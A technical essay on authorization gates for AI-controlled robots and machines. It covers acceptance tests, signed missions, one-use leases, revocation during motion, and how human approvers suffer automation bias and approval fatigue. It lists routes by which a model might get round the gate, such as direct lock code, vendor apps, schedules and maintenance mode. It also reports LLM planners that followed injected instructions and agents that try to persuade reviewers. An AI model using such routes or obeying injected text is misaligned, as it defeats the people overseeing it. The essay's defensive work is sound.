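### Acceptance tests

Before the robot goes on duty, the warehouse should test whether the gate stops unapproved actions. The tester should send commands directly to each component, as an attacker who controlled the model might, and read each result from the bolt sensor. If the tester only asked the model to misbehave, the model might refuse, and a missing check could go unnoticed.

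One test has to confirm that the lock moves the bolt when it should, because a lock with a dead battery would pass every test in which the bolt is supposed to stay still.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| **Valid approval:** the supervisor approves locking gate 4 in time. | The bolt closes once. The record contains the proposal, the approver and the sensor reading. |
| **Missing approval:** the executor receives the command without a proposal number, or with the number of a pending proposal. | The bolt does not move, and the gate logs a refusal. A pending proposal stays pending. |
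| **Approval in text:** a chat message, or a sign in front of the camera, claims that the supervisor has approved. | The proposal stays pending. |
| **Wrong person:** a guard without the right to approve presses "approve". | The proposal stays pending, and the gate logs the guard's attempt. |
| **Rejected proposal:** after a rejection, the tester tells the executor to proceed, then presses "approve" on a screen that was already open. | The bolt does not move. The proposal stays rejected both times. |
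| **Late answer:** the supervisor presses "approve" after the deadline. | The proposal stays expired, and the screen tells her that her approval had no effect. |
| **Expired approval:** the executor tries to start after the approval has ended. | The bolt does not move, and the proposal becomes expired. |
| **Duplicate approval:** the supervisor presses "approve" twice, or the network delivers her answer twice. | The gate records one approval, and the lock receives one command. |
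| **Duplicate command:** two requests to carry out the same approval arrive together. | The executor carries out one and refuses the other. |
| **Approval service fails before an answer:** the tester disconnects it while a proposal is pending. | The bolt does not move, and the guard room learns that the service is down. If the deadline has passed when the service returns, the proposal expires. |
| **Approval service fails after an answer:** the tester disconnects it before the executor starts. | The executor cannot confirm the approval, so the bolt does not move. |

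The tests of the approval service follow OpenAI's advice for cybersecurity work, which is to record every decision and to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable. A developer might let the executor keep its own copy of approvals so that it can work through a network failure. The last test in the table would detect that copy, which might otherwise let the executor move the bolt on an approval that the supervisor had since withdrawn.

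To find the alternative routes, the tester should start at the lock and list every account, device and program from which it accepts commands. The same exercise for the wheels and the radio would cover following a person and calling the police. At gate 4, the list might produce these tests:

| Alternative route | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The model runs code that contacts the lock directly. | The lock refuses, because the command has no valid credential. |
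| Another agent, or an old version of the "lock gate" tool, sends the command. | The executor refuses without an approved proposal. |
| The model calls "secure area", which includes gate 4. | The gate creates a separate proposal for each lock, and no bolt moves before approval. |
| The model tries the manufacturer's phone app or website. | The login fails, because the AI system has no account. |
| The model adds "lock gate 4 at 02:30" to the nightly schedule. | The system refuses the entry or creates a proposal that needs approval. |
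| The model tries to turn on maintenance mode. | The system refuses, because only a technician at the lock can turn it on. |
| The model tells the robot to park across gate 4. | The executor keeps the robot clear of the exit until someone approves. |

Passing all these tests doesn't prove that no other route exists. Anderson made this point about "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into computer systems to test their security. A team's failure to break in would not have shown that the system was secure. Every team that the panel knew of had succeeded.

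Anderson also warned that a secure design has to include protection against uncooperative users, because adding it later rarely works. This is a reason for the warehouse to choose a lock that can refuse every credential except the executor's. If the lock accepts commands from any device on the building's network, the gate's software can't block those commands. The warehouse should also repeat the tests whenever it adds a tool or an account or updates software, since any of these changes can open a new route to the bolt.

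## Tying an approval to one exact action

Even when a lock accepts commands only from the executor, the executor can close it using an approval that no longer fits the situation. Suppose that at 02:17 the supervisor approves locking gate 4, and at 02:19 the executor starts to lock it. The table shows what can go wrong in those two minutes or afterward.

| What changes | Example at gate 4 | Protection |
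|---|---|---|
| The action | The supervisor approved "lock gate 4", but the executor receives "lock gate 5". | Compare the command with the exact action she approved. |
| The scene | The person has crawled into the gateway. | Check current sensor readings before and during the motion. |
| The permission | The supervisor has withdrawn her approval because an ambulance is on its way. | Check for revocation before and during the motion. |
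| The number of uses | A guard reopens the gate for the ambulance, and the executor locks it again on the same approval. | Mark the approval as used. |

### Hashes, signatures, one-use numbers and expiry times

A *hash* is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing "gate 4" to "gate 5" gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share a hash. An approval can therefore contain the hash of a long list of motor positions instead of the list itself. The executor hashes the list it receives and checks that the result matches the hash in the approval.

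A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The supervisor signs the record with her private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature came from that key and that nobody has altered the record since.

A *one-use number*, or *nonce*, appears in only one approval. The executor stores the number when it uses the approval and refuses that number from then on. An *expiry time* ends the approval at a set moment, even if nobody has used it.

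A signature can't show whether an approval is still in force. If the supervisor signs at 02:17 and withdraws the approval at 02:18, the signature remains valid. *AgentCap* (2026), an authorization system for software agents, therefore uses signatures only for facts that don't change, such as the agent, the action and the resource. Before each execution, a gateway also checks whether the approval has expired or been revoked and how many uses are left.

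An expiry time solves only part of the problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes "authorization decay", in which authority becomes stale as a task progresses, and notes that a permission may outlast its task. If the approval for gate 4 lasts until 02:30 but the person gets up and leaves at 02:20, the executor could still lock the gate during those ten minutes, when there is no longer a reason to. A much shorter limit might expire before the executor could start.

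### Safe actions and authorized actions

A robot can do something harmless that nobody with authority asked for. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot that has to carry a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera captures a printed notice that Station 101 is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The robot's language model plans a route to Station 103 without collisions or excessive speed. A physical safety check would pass this route, although the operator chose Station 101.

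The researchers define safety and authorization as two separate *predicates*, conditions that are either true or false. For a robot in state *s* that is considering action *a* at time *t* under mission *M*, they are:

safe: S(*s*, *a*) = 1

authorized: *a* ∈ Π_M(*s*, *t*)

S is 1 if the safety rules allow the action in that state and 0 if they don't. Π_M(*s*, *t*) is the set of actions that the mission permits in that state at that time, and ∈ means "belongs to". The robot may take an action only if S is 1 and the action belongs to Π_M(*s*, *t*). This rules out driving to Station 103, which is safe but unauthorized, and driving to Station 101 through a crowd at full speed, which would be authorized but unsafe. Because the set depends on time, the drive to Station 101 becomes unauthorized after 14:30.

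### A signed mission

In this design, software turns the operator's request into a structured mission. The mission names the robot and lists the actions, objects and regions it may use. It also includes numeric limits, required conditions, an expiry time, a single-use number and a version number. A language model may suggest these entries, but the operator has to confirm them. A hash of the mission is then signed with the operator's key, and ordinary code checks each proposed action against the mission.

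One signature can cover all the steps of a delivery, so a person doesn't have to approve every movement. For gate 4, the supervisor could sign a much narrower mission that permits one robot to lock that gate once.

Every piece of information also carries a label showing its source, such as the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera or the language model. Text from the camera can describe the surroundings but cannot change the destination, even if it comes from an official-looking notice. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator can sign a new version of the mission that names Station 103. Waiting for the operator's signature delays a genuine change, but the rule works even if the robot can't tell a genuine notice from a fake one.

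Chepuri and Srivastava tested the design with two language models as planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, and gave them untrusted instructions that contradicted the mission. The planners deviated from the mission in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate rejected all 109 resulting actions. The deviation rate ranged from 18.3% in one set of trials with Claude to 83.3% in one with Qwen. Switching planners could therefore greatly change the number of bad proposals, but the gate would apply the same rule to all of them.

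The researchers call these results preliminary. They did not connect the gate to a simulator or a physical robot, so each trial ended with a decision about an action in symbolic form. Most decisions consisted of comparing an entry, such as the destination, with the signed mission, so the 109 rejections mainly show that the program follows its own rule. In a separate test, the gate accepted all seven legitimate actions, but that is too few to show how often it would block useful work.

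### A lease for one movement

A signed mission limits what a robot may do but can leave open how it moves. In *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion*, Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues (2026) tie permission to the movement itself. They simulated a 30-ton excavator that digs, swings its loaded bucket and dumps the soil at a site the operator has approved.

The operator sets out the permitted sites, skills and limits in a contract and issues a permission that can be revoked at any time. A planner, which may be a language model, proposes a skill, a destination, a target and a speed. Other software then calculates the angles of the machine's swing, boom, arm and bucket at each moment. If this motion passes the checks on authority and mechanics, a gateway issues a *lease*, an approval that works once:

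L = MAC_K(n, r, H(a), H(T), H(x₀), H(M), C, B, t₀, tₑ)

MAC stands for *message authentication code*, a tag that the gateway computes with its secret key, K, from everything in the brackets. If anyone changes an item, the tag no longer matches. H means "the hash of".

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | One-use number |
| r | Identity of the request |
| H(a) | Hash of the action: skill, destination, target and speed |
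| H(T) | Hash of the complete motion |
| H(x₀) | Hash of the machine's measured state when the gateway approved the motion |
| H(M) | Hash of the current version of the contract |
| C | The operator's permission, which must lie within the contract |
| B | The range of joint angles from which the motion may start |
| t₀, tₑ | Times at which the lease begins and expires |

The lease contains separate hashes of the action and the motion because several motions could carry out the same action. With only the action hash, H(a), someone could keep the action "dump at the approved site" but substitute a path that swings the bucket the other way.

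Unlike a digital signature, a MAC is created and checked with the same secret key. It can show that the gateway issued the lease, but not who gave permission. At the warehouse, the gateway could issue a lease for the bolt, but the approval record would still need the supervisor's signature or a decision she made while logged in.

### The check at dispatch

*Dispatch* is the moment when the gateway releases the motion to the machine. In the excavator simulations with a full bucket, this happened about a second after approval. The gateway goes through five steps:

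1. It checks that the lease is genuine, unexpired and unused, and that it still controls the command path to the machine.
2. It hashes the action, the motion, the recorded starting state and the current contract, and compares the results with the lease.
3. It checks again that the operator's permission covers the action.
4. It measures the joints and checks that they are within the permitted starting range.
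5. It marks the lease as used and then releases the motion.

No other program can change the lease or the list of revocations during these steps. Otherwise, a revocation could arrive between steps 3 and 5 and go unnoticed. A revocation takes effect either before the steps and blocks the dispatch, or after them, when monitoring has to detect it.

Step 4 permits some drift because a heavy machine rarely stays in exactly the same position. All 52 delayed dispatches in the loaded simulations involved some movement of the joints, up to 0.0033 radians (about 0.2 degrees). A gateway that required an exact match would have refused every one. The researchers instead calculate a permitted drift, ρ, for each motion:

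ρ = smallest margin along the motion − allowance for movement between samples

The margin is how far the joints and hydraulic cylinders are from their limits. The software samples it at 81 points in each phase of the motion, and the allowance covers what could happen between them. If the result is negative, ρ is zero. For the excavator's motions, ρ was between 0.096 and 0.115 radians, or about 5.5 to 6.6 degrees.

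This tolerance covers the machine's joints but not its surroundings. If a worker walked into the excavator's path after approval, the joint angles would stay the same and step 4 would still pass. The gateway also reuses the mechanical check from the time of approval instead of repeating it.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026), a proposal for software agents, adds a hash of the information a decision relied on. If that information has changed, the executor cannot use the approval for the original action. At gate 4, the warehouse could hash a few facts that matter to the decision, such as whether the gateway is clear and whether an ambulance is on its way. A hash of the camera image would be useless because it would change with every frame.

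### Which checks stopped unauthorized motions

Heydari Shahna and colleagues tested 14 versions of the gateway on 552 attack cases and 120 benign ones. The table gives the number of unauthorized dispatches for six of them.

| Version | Unauthorized dispatches in 552 attack cases |
|---|---|
| No checks | 504 |
| Physics check only | 504 |
| Mission limits only | 240 |
| Mission limits and physics check | 240 |
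| Full check at approval, but only the token at dispatch | 120 |
| Full gate | 0 |

The other 48 attacks could not have caused an unauthorized dispatch under any version, so 504 unauthorized dispatches was the worst possible result. The physics check stopped none of these 504, because an excavator can dump soil smoothly in the wrong place.

The version that checked only the token at dispatch confirmed that the token was genuine, unexpired and unused. It failed in 120 cases where someone had revoked the permission, replaced the contract or target, or changed the machine's state after approval, although the token was still valid.

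The full gate also admitted all 120 benign cases. A version that required the machine's state to match exactly blocked every attack too, but refused 24 benign cases in which the tool's tip had moved 4 millimeters, within the 10-millimeter limit for this set of tests.

The researchers designed both the attacks and the gate, so a result of zero covers only the kinds of attack they thought of. They also ran automated searches that changed the attack after each refusal, and all 5,120 attempts against the full gate failed. This is better evidence than the fixed cases alone, although the searches started from the same kinds of attack.

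One loaded-bucket simulation shows why the lease includes the motion. The researchers used the approval for the original site to submit a motion that dumped soil on another permitted pad. The simpler checks passed it because the approval and the motion were each legitimate. The full gate rejected it because it did not match the lease, then carried out the approved motion.

### Withdrawing permission during a motion

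The excavator begins to dump its load 11.3 seconds after dispatch, and the operator may close the site in the meantime. The full system therefore checks the permission, the contract and the joint angles every 10 milliseconds while the machine moves. If the permission has ended, the contract has changed or a joint is too far from its planned path, the system stops the motion, and the machine needs a new lease to continue.

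To test this, the researchers closed the site at ten different moments in each of four digging scenarios. Without supervision during the motion, the excavator continued and dropped up to 1.23 cubic meters of soil, a full load, in the closed area. With supervision, no soil fell there if the closure came before dumping began. If the closure came during dumping, up to 0.33 cubic meters fell, including soil already in the air, which revoking the approval could not stop.

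Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, also found that checking an action only before it starts is not enough. They simulated a robot arm on a mobile base and introduced problems after it began moving, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. Systems that checked only beforehand detected none of these problems and continued unsafely every time. With monitoring during the motion, they continued unsafely 22.2% of the time.

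But this monitoring detected only 24.8% of the cases in which a person came too close, mainly because it ignored people in environments not marked as shared with humans. A patrol robot would need to check for people everywhere. The simulation's detection rates also depended on sensitivity settings the researchers chose, so the rates don't predict how well real sensors would work.

Some designs don't interrupt a motion. In *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), a framework for groups of robots, a revocation takes effect only at the next request. That might be acceptable for a bolt that closes in half a second, but it would be unacceptable for following someone through the warehouse, because the robot could continue for minutes after the supervisor had told it to stop.

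A revocation must also apply to commands that are already waiting. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a software agent can confirm a cancellation while a message in another service's queue still leads to an action. Khan (2026) tested six widely used software frameworks in *Stop Means Stop* and found none in which pausing, canceling and timing out reliably prevented further actions.

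*NavGPT-3* (2026), a navigation system for robots, uses a version number to reject old commands. The number goes up whenever someone revokes or replaces the permission to move, and each command carries the number that was current when the system issued it. Suppose the supervisor gives the robot approval to follow a person under version 7 and then withdraws it, which raises the number to 8. The robot's final filter ignores any command that carries a 7, even if the model sent it before the revocation. If no valid command remains, the robot stops.

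### Freezing the machine or planning a stop

The simplest way to stop the excavator is to freeze its *reference*, the joint positions that the controller is moving it toward at each moment. But a loaded arm in full swing has enough momentum to overshoot the frozen position, and the motor then has to pull it back.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues instead calculate a short stopping motion. Each joint follows a curve with six coefficients, where τ is the time since the stop began:

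u(τ) = c₀ + c₁τ + c₂τ² + c₃τ³ + c₄τ⁴ + c₅τ⁵

Six conditions determine the coefficients. The curve must start at the reference's current position, speed and acceleration, and end at a chosen position with zero speed and acceleration. The software tries durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds and takes the shortest that passes its checks on joint limits, cylinder travel, hydraulic flow and acceleration. It also curls the bucket back to keep the soil in.

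The table compares the worst results for the two methods. The first row covers revocations during dumping, and the others cover revocations while the loaded arm was swinging.

| | Frozen reference | Planned stop |
|---|---|---|
| Soil in the closed area | 0.24 m³ | 0.33 m³ |
| Peak swing torque, as a share of the nominal limit | 102% | 74% |
| Time until the machine settled | 6.3 s | 2.1 s |
| Swing back after overshooting | 24.9° | 0.05° |

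Freezing kept slightly more soil out of the closed area, but it pushed the swing motor to its limit and made the arm swing back by almost 25 degrees. Someone standing beside the machine might not expect it to reverse after a stop command. The planned stop was much smoother, but without curling the bucket it let up to 0.51 cubic meters of soil fall in the closed area.

The arm could also turn by up to 33 degrees during the planned stop. The checks on the stopping motion do not cover people in the arm's path, so a construction site would have to keep that whole area clear. The software took a median of 142 milliseconds to calculate the stop, and the simulation paused the excavator during the calculation. A physical excavator would keep moving, so it might spill more soil or stop less smoothly.

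The right way to stop depends on the action. If the supervisor tells the patrol robot to stop following someone, the robot should slow down and move out of the way instead of halting in a doorway. If she withdraws her approval while the bolt on gate 4 is closing, stopping it midway could leave the gate partly locked, so the executor should return the bolt to the open position. The original approval should already permit this.

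### One approval and several tokens

A one-use number prevents the executor from using the same token twice, but the system might issue a second token for the same decision. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who confirms one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds, but the message confirming it gets lost. The AI agent asks again, receives a new token and sends another $500.

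To see how often agents repeat requests in this way, the researchers ran 10,152 trials in which the agent could not tell whether its action had worked. The agents made an equivalent request in 39.8% of all trials, and in 58.0% of the trials where the acknowledgement had been lost. The system with ordinary one-use tokens refused the old token each time but issued a new one for every repeated request.

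Xu and colleagues solved this by keeping a lasting record of the person's decision, the exact action and the number of permitted uses. All tokens for that decision draw on the same record, so a new token does not add a use. A version that kept the record on a server and used no such tokens worked equally well, which shows that the protection comes from the record.

The record must identify an action the same way however the request is worded. If the software treated "lock gate 4" and "close the bolt at G4" as different actions, one approval might count twice. In tests with 648 pairs of requests, rules written for each tool reduced the share of unrecognized equivalent requests from 13.9% to 0.9%.

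These tests involved software actions such as payments and messages, where the receiving service can prevent a repeated effect by recognizing the request's number and returning the earlier result. The patrol robot's wheel controller would need the same ability to avoid repeating a movement.

### What the proofs assume

Heydari Shahna and colleagues prove that every motion the gateway dispatches matches the approved one under the current contract, and that no lease works twice. They also prove that the system detects a revocation within one monitoring interval, which was 10 milliseconds in the simulation. The proof rests on these assumptions:

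- Nobody can forge the gateway's tag or find two different inputs with the same hash.
- The sensors, the clock and the software that generates and checks motions are trustworthy.
- The gateway is the only path by which commands can reach the machine.
- A revocation cannot take effect in the middle of a dispatch.

The proof guarantees a stop only if the software finds a suitable one within the assumed time. It does not cover how much soil will fall.

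The assumption about sensors is hard to meet. Chepuri and Srivastava, whose proofs also rely on trusted information about the robot's state, give the example of a robot whose software reports that it is in Room 101 when it is in Room 103. The gate would then work as designed but apply the rules for Room 101. The assumption of a single command path fails if a maintenance tool can drive the motors directly, for the same reason that a forgotten phone app could open gate 4.

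Even if all the assumptions hold, a validly signed mission can still be badly chosen. In Chepuri and Srivastava's tests, the gate let a robot return to base. The researchers had meant to allow this only when the robot's battery was low, but they had left that condition out of the mission. After they added it, the gate rejected the same action.

The supervisor could make a similar mistake by choosing gate 5 from a menu when she means gate 4. Her signature would be genuine and every hash would match, so the executor would lock the wrong gate. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend showing the operator a compact version of the mission before the operator signs it, with the permissions that create physical or privacy risks highlighted. For the warehouse, that screen could also show the chosen gate on a map beside its live camera image, so the supervisor can check that the injured person is there.

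## How well human approvers judge

Signatures and hashes can prove which gate the supervisor agreed to lock, but not whether she was right to agree. The robot's advice can distort her judgment through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice over one's own evidence. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, describes students who followed a robot away from the fire exits in a simulated emergency, and an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

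### A simulated decision to fire a missile

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments in which people decided whether a drone should fire a missile. Each participant went through 12 trials with the same steps:

1. Eight aerial photographs appear for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol that marks the place as occupied by enemies or by civilians.
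2. One photograph reappears without its symbol. The participant says which symbol it had and rates their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. A robot agrees or disagrees.
4. The participant answers again and gives a new confidence rating.
5. The participant fires the missile or withdraws.

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. They did not know that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them in half of the trials, whatever the right answer was.

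| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 adults online |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

In the second experiment, participants who had heard the robot disagree did worse than chance. Most participants had been correct, and because there were only two possible answers, the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted a correct participant.

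The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized humanoid robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. In the second, participants reversed 65.1% of their identifications when a machine gave its opinion only in a text box, compared with 67.9% when an animated humanoid gave it. A plain message in the guard room might therefore influence the supervisor as much as a talking robot would. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to defer to it.

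Participants also became about 16 points more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was uninformative. A supervisor could likewise feel surer that the person at gate 4 has a knife just because the robot reported one.

Participants were less willing to change their answer from civilians to enemies than from enemies to civilians. The researchers suggest that people may resist bad advice to cause harm more than bad advice to hold back. That resistance could help when an action is obviously harmful, but approvers may not see an action like locking a gate as harmful.

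The percentages do not carry over to a warehouse. The researchers chose images that would leave people uncertain, and they gave no feedback, so participants could not discover that the robot was useless. They did not model the task on military practice, and their participants were not trained soldiers or guards. A supervisor who can reopen an image and phone a guard has much more information than participants who only glimpsed a photograph. The findings are most relevant when the image stays ambiguous however long she looks.

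### Errors that outlast the advice

People can also adopt a machine's mistakes and repeat them when they no longer have its help. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an invented disease. Participants classified simulated tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 cells in two colors, by the more common color. Some participants saw advice from a fictitious AI system, which was right for every kind of sample except a 40 to 60 mix, for which it was always wrong.

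The task was easy without advice. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who worked alone misclassified an average of 0.69 of the ten misleading samples, compared with 2.21 for those who saw the advice.

In the next two experiments, the researchers took the advice away partway through. The table shows the error rates for the misleading samples.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
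| **Experiment 2:** advice, then none | 35% | 18% |
| **Experiment 2:** no advice in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| **Experiment 3:** advice, then none | 37% | 33% |
| **Experiment 3:** no advice, then advice | 7% | 37% |

In the third experiment, 80.7% of participants noticed that the AI system made mistakes, yet many still relied on it. Telling a supervisor that the system is sometimes wrong may therefore do little good unless she also knows when it is likely to be wrong.

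If the robot's model keeps mistaking tape dispensers for knives, the supervisor may keep making the same mistake for a while after the warehouse replaces the model. The experiments tested people soon after the advice stopped, so they do not show how long the effect lasts. The participants were also students and online volunteers, who had no experience of the task to compare with the advice.

### Approval fatigue

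Participants in these experiments judged 12 to 85 cases each, while a supervisor might judge hundreds in one night. Programmers who use AI agents already face similar numbers of decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests and described *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the acceptance rate at 97%.

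A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject those 30 and approve the other 97%. Someone who approved 97% of requests at random would let through about 29 of the dangerous ones.

To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

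Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making the classifier the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. A command in code is harder to picture than a person beside a gate. The drop during a session is probably more relevant to the warehouse than the 13.6%, because people in a guard room also get the same kind of request again and again.

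Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of single requests. People could be more likely to read a plan because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve and may appear less often. But users may also reject a safe plan because they want something different, so the 39% does not measure how well they detect danger. If the robot proposes locking three gates, one screen could show the whole plan and still require the approver to decide on each gate separately.

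Frequent approval requests also lead people to switch them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A warehouse supervisor who tired of the robot's requests might ask for a similar button, which would be a sign that the robot asks too often.

### What the approver should see

An approver can catch a mistake only if the screen gives her something to check the robot's claims against. For gate 4, the screen could contain five items:

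| Item | What the screen shows | What it helps the supervisor notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Source image** | The image from 02:15 beside the live view | The "knife" is a tape dispenser, or the person has moved. |
| **Exact action** | "Lock gate 4 now. It stays locked until a guard opens it." | The robot has named the wrong gate, or the lock will last longer than she expected. |
| **Consequences** | "Nobody can leave through gate 4. An ambulance would have to use gate 1." | Locking the gate could delay help. |
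| **Uncertainty** | "Cannot tell whether the person is injured." | The proposal rests on a guess. |
| **Alternatives** | "Speak to the person", "Send a guard", "Keep watching" | A milder action might be enough. |

The list of alternatives matters because a screen with only "approve" and "reject" limits the person to accepting or refusing the robot's proposal. Someone who rejects the lock may still want the robot to do something else.

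The information about consequences should come from the site's own plans where possible, so that it does not repeat an error in the model's proposal.

The supervisor should see the robot's argument for its proposal last, if at all. An agent may try to persuade its approver, for example by claiming that she allowed the same thing earlier. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its automatic reviewer reads, so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision. In tests, the reviewer performed worse when it also read those messages and the results of earlier tool calls. That reviewer is a language model, and people may respond differently, but the supervisor loses little by looking at the image before reading the robot's reasons.

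### Judging before seeing the advice

The warehouse could go further and hide the robot's proposal until the supervisor has looked at the image and recorded her own answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite some evidence for this from Buçinca and colleagues, who found that *cognitive forcing functions*, features that make people think before they accept advice, reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. For graver decisions, Holbrook and colleagues suggest delaying the advice to allow a period of deliberation, or showing it only on request.

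This approach had limits in their own study, where every participant answered before the robot spoke and most still changed their answer when it disagreed. In the third experiment by Vicente and Matute, one group classified 40 samples alone before the advice began. Its error rate then rose to 37%, the same as for people who had the advice from the start. However, this group had only practised on earlier samples and did not make a separate judgment on each new one.

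Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, measured how far people move from a first answer. Their 89 participants estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, saw a machine's estimate and then answered again. A common measure of the change is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (*B* − *A*) ÷ (*R* − *A*)

*A* is the person's first answer, *R* is the machine's recommendation and *B* is the person's second answer. If the supervisor puts the chance of a knife at 20%, the robot's estimate is 80% and she revises hers to 50%, the weight is (50 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the robot, and 1 means she adopted its answer.

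The model that best explained the behavior of Love and colleagues' participants was a simple one in which people average their own answer and the machine's. Averaging can cancel out errors when both are about equally accurate, but it pulls a good judge toward a bad machine's answer. It also has no direct equivalent for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether the supervisor should lock a gate.

People do not always defer to machines. Love and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. The participants preferred their own judgment to the output of a machine that was more accurate than they were.

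Whether the supervisor should change her mind depends on how accurate she and the robot are. Suppose each question has two possible answers, she is right 70% of the time, and her mistakes are independent of the robot's. The table shows what would happen in 100 cases.

| | Robot right 90% of the time | Robot right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree and the robot is right | 30 × 0.9 = 27 | 30 × 0.5 = 15 |
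| They disagree and the supervisor is right | 70 × 0.1 = 7 | 70 × 0.5 = 35 |

Following the better robot in every disagreement would correct 27 mistakes and introduce 7, while following the worse one would correct 15 and introduce 35. The warehouse can find out which robot it has only if it records her first answer and later checks who was right.

This record may be a better reason to ask for a first answer than any protection against bias. It also shows which cases need more evidence, because her answer differs from the robot's. In those cases, the approval screen could ask for a view from another camera or a report from a guard instead of inviting her to click again. The extra step must not delay urgent help, so the alert about a person on the ground should still appear at once, and only the proposal to lock the gate should wait.

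### Time for each proposal

An approver who reviews 40 proposals an hour has 90 seconds for each, and one who reviews 120 has 30. Suppose a proper check takes 60 seconds: 10 to read the action, 20 to study the image, 20 to look at the live view and 10 to consider the alternatives.

| Proposals per hour | Time available for each | Work per hour at 60 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 seconds | 20 minutes |
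| 40 | 90 seconds | 40 minutes |
| 60 | 60 seconds | 60 minutes |
| 120 | 30 seconds | 120 minutes |

At 120 proposals an hour, one supervisor would have to skip half of every check. Two could keep up only if they had no other duties and the proposals arrived at a steady rate.

Proposals rarely arrive evenly. If they arrive at random at an average of 40 an hour, the chance that the next one appears within 60 seconds is:

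1 − e^(−60/90) ≈ 0.49

About half the time, a new proposal arrives before she can finish checking the last one, even though the average gap leaves her 30 seconds to spare. At 20 proposals an hour, this still happens 28% of the time. Real proposals may bunch together even more, because one intruder can set off several cameras.

The rate of proposals also affects how soon fatigue sets in. The supervisor reaches her fiftieth proposal after 75 minutes at 40 an hour, and after 25 minutes at 120 an hour. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after their first fifty proposals. That figure may not hold for guards, but the warehouse should compare its supervisors' decisions early and late in a shift.

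Faster software makes the problem worse unless the number of approvers grows too. The Straits Times describes military systems that cut the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours to minutes or even seconds. A person may still make the final decision, but has less and less time to exercise control.

### Planted test cases

The warehouse can plant bad proposals to measure how many its approvers catch. Airports use this method in X-ray screening, where it is called *threat image projection*. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag, and the screener learns afterward that it was a test.

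For the patrol robot, a planted test could work like this:

1. The software creates a proposal with a known fault, such as an image of gate 4 beside the action "lock gate 5".
2. The authorization gate marks the proposal as a test in a record that the approver cannot see. The executor refuses anything with this mark, so a mistaken approval moves no bolt.
3. The supervisor approves or rejects the proposal.
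4. The screen tells her that it was a test and points out the fault.

Anthropic protected its testers in a similar way. It changed only the text of the request, so an approval never ran the dangerous command.

Some of the planted proposals should be sound. Otherwise, a supervisor who rejected everything would get a perfect score, although she would also be refusing help to injured people.

If one proposal in 50 is a test and the robot makes 40 proposals an hour, an eight-hour shift contains about six tests, too few to judge one person. If an approver catches 8 of 10 faulty proposals, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97% (a 95% confidence interval). If she catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%, but collecting 100 tests with faulty proposals would take at least 16 shifts.

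The score also depends on the choice of faults. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, so its testers might have caught even fewer subtle ones. If the warehouse always uses the same stock photographs, supervisors will learn to recognize the tests and may do well on them while missing real mistakes. A test must also never distract supervisors from an emergency, so the software should plant one only when no real proposal is waiting.

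### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). These people must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, override it and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The last requirement is a reason to plan in advance how a moving machine will stop, instead of simply cutting its power.

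The system must also enable these people to remain aware of automation bias. The experiments suggest that awareness is not enough, since many participants followed bad advice even after being warned or noticing mistakes. A company that only puts a warning on the approval screen might satisfy the wording of this requirement without improving anyone's decisions.

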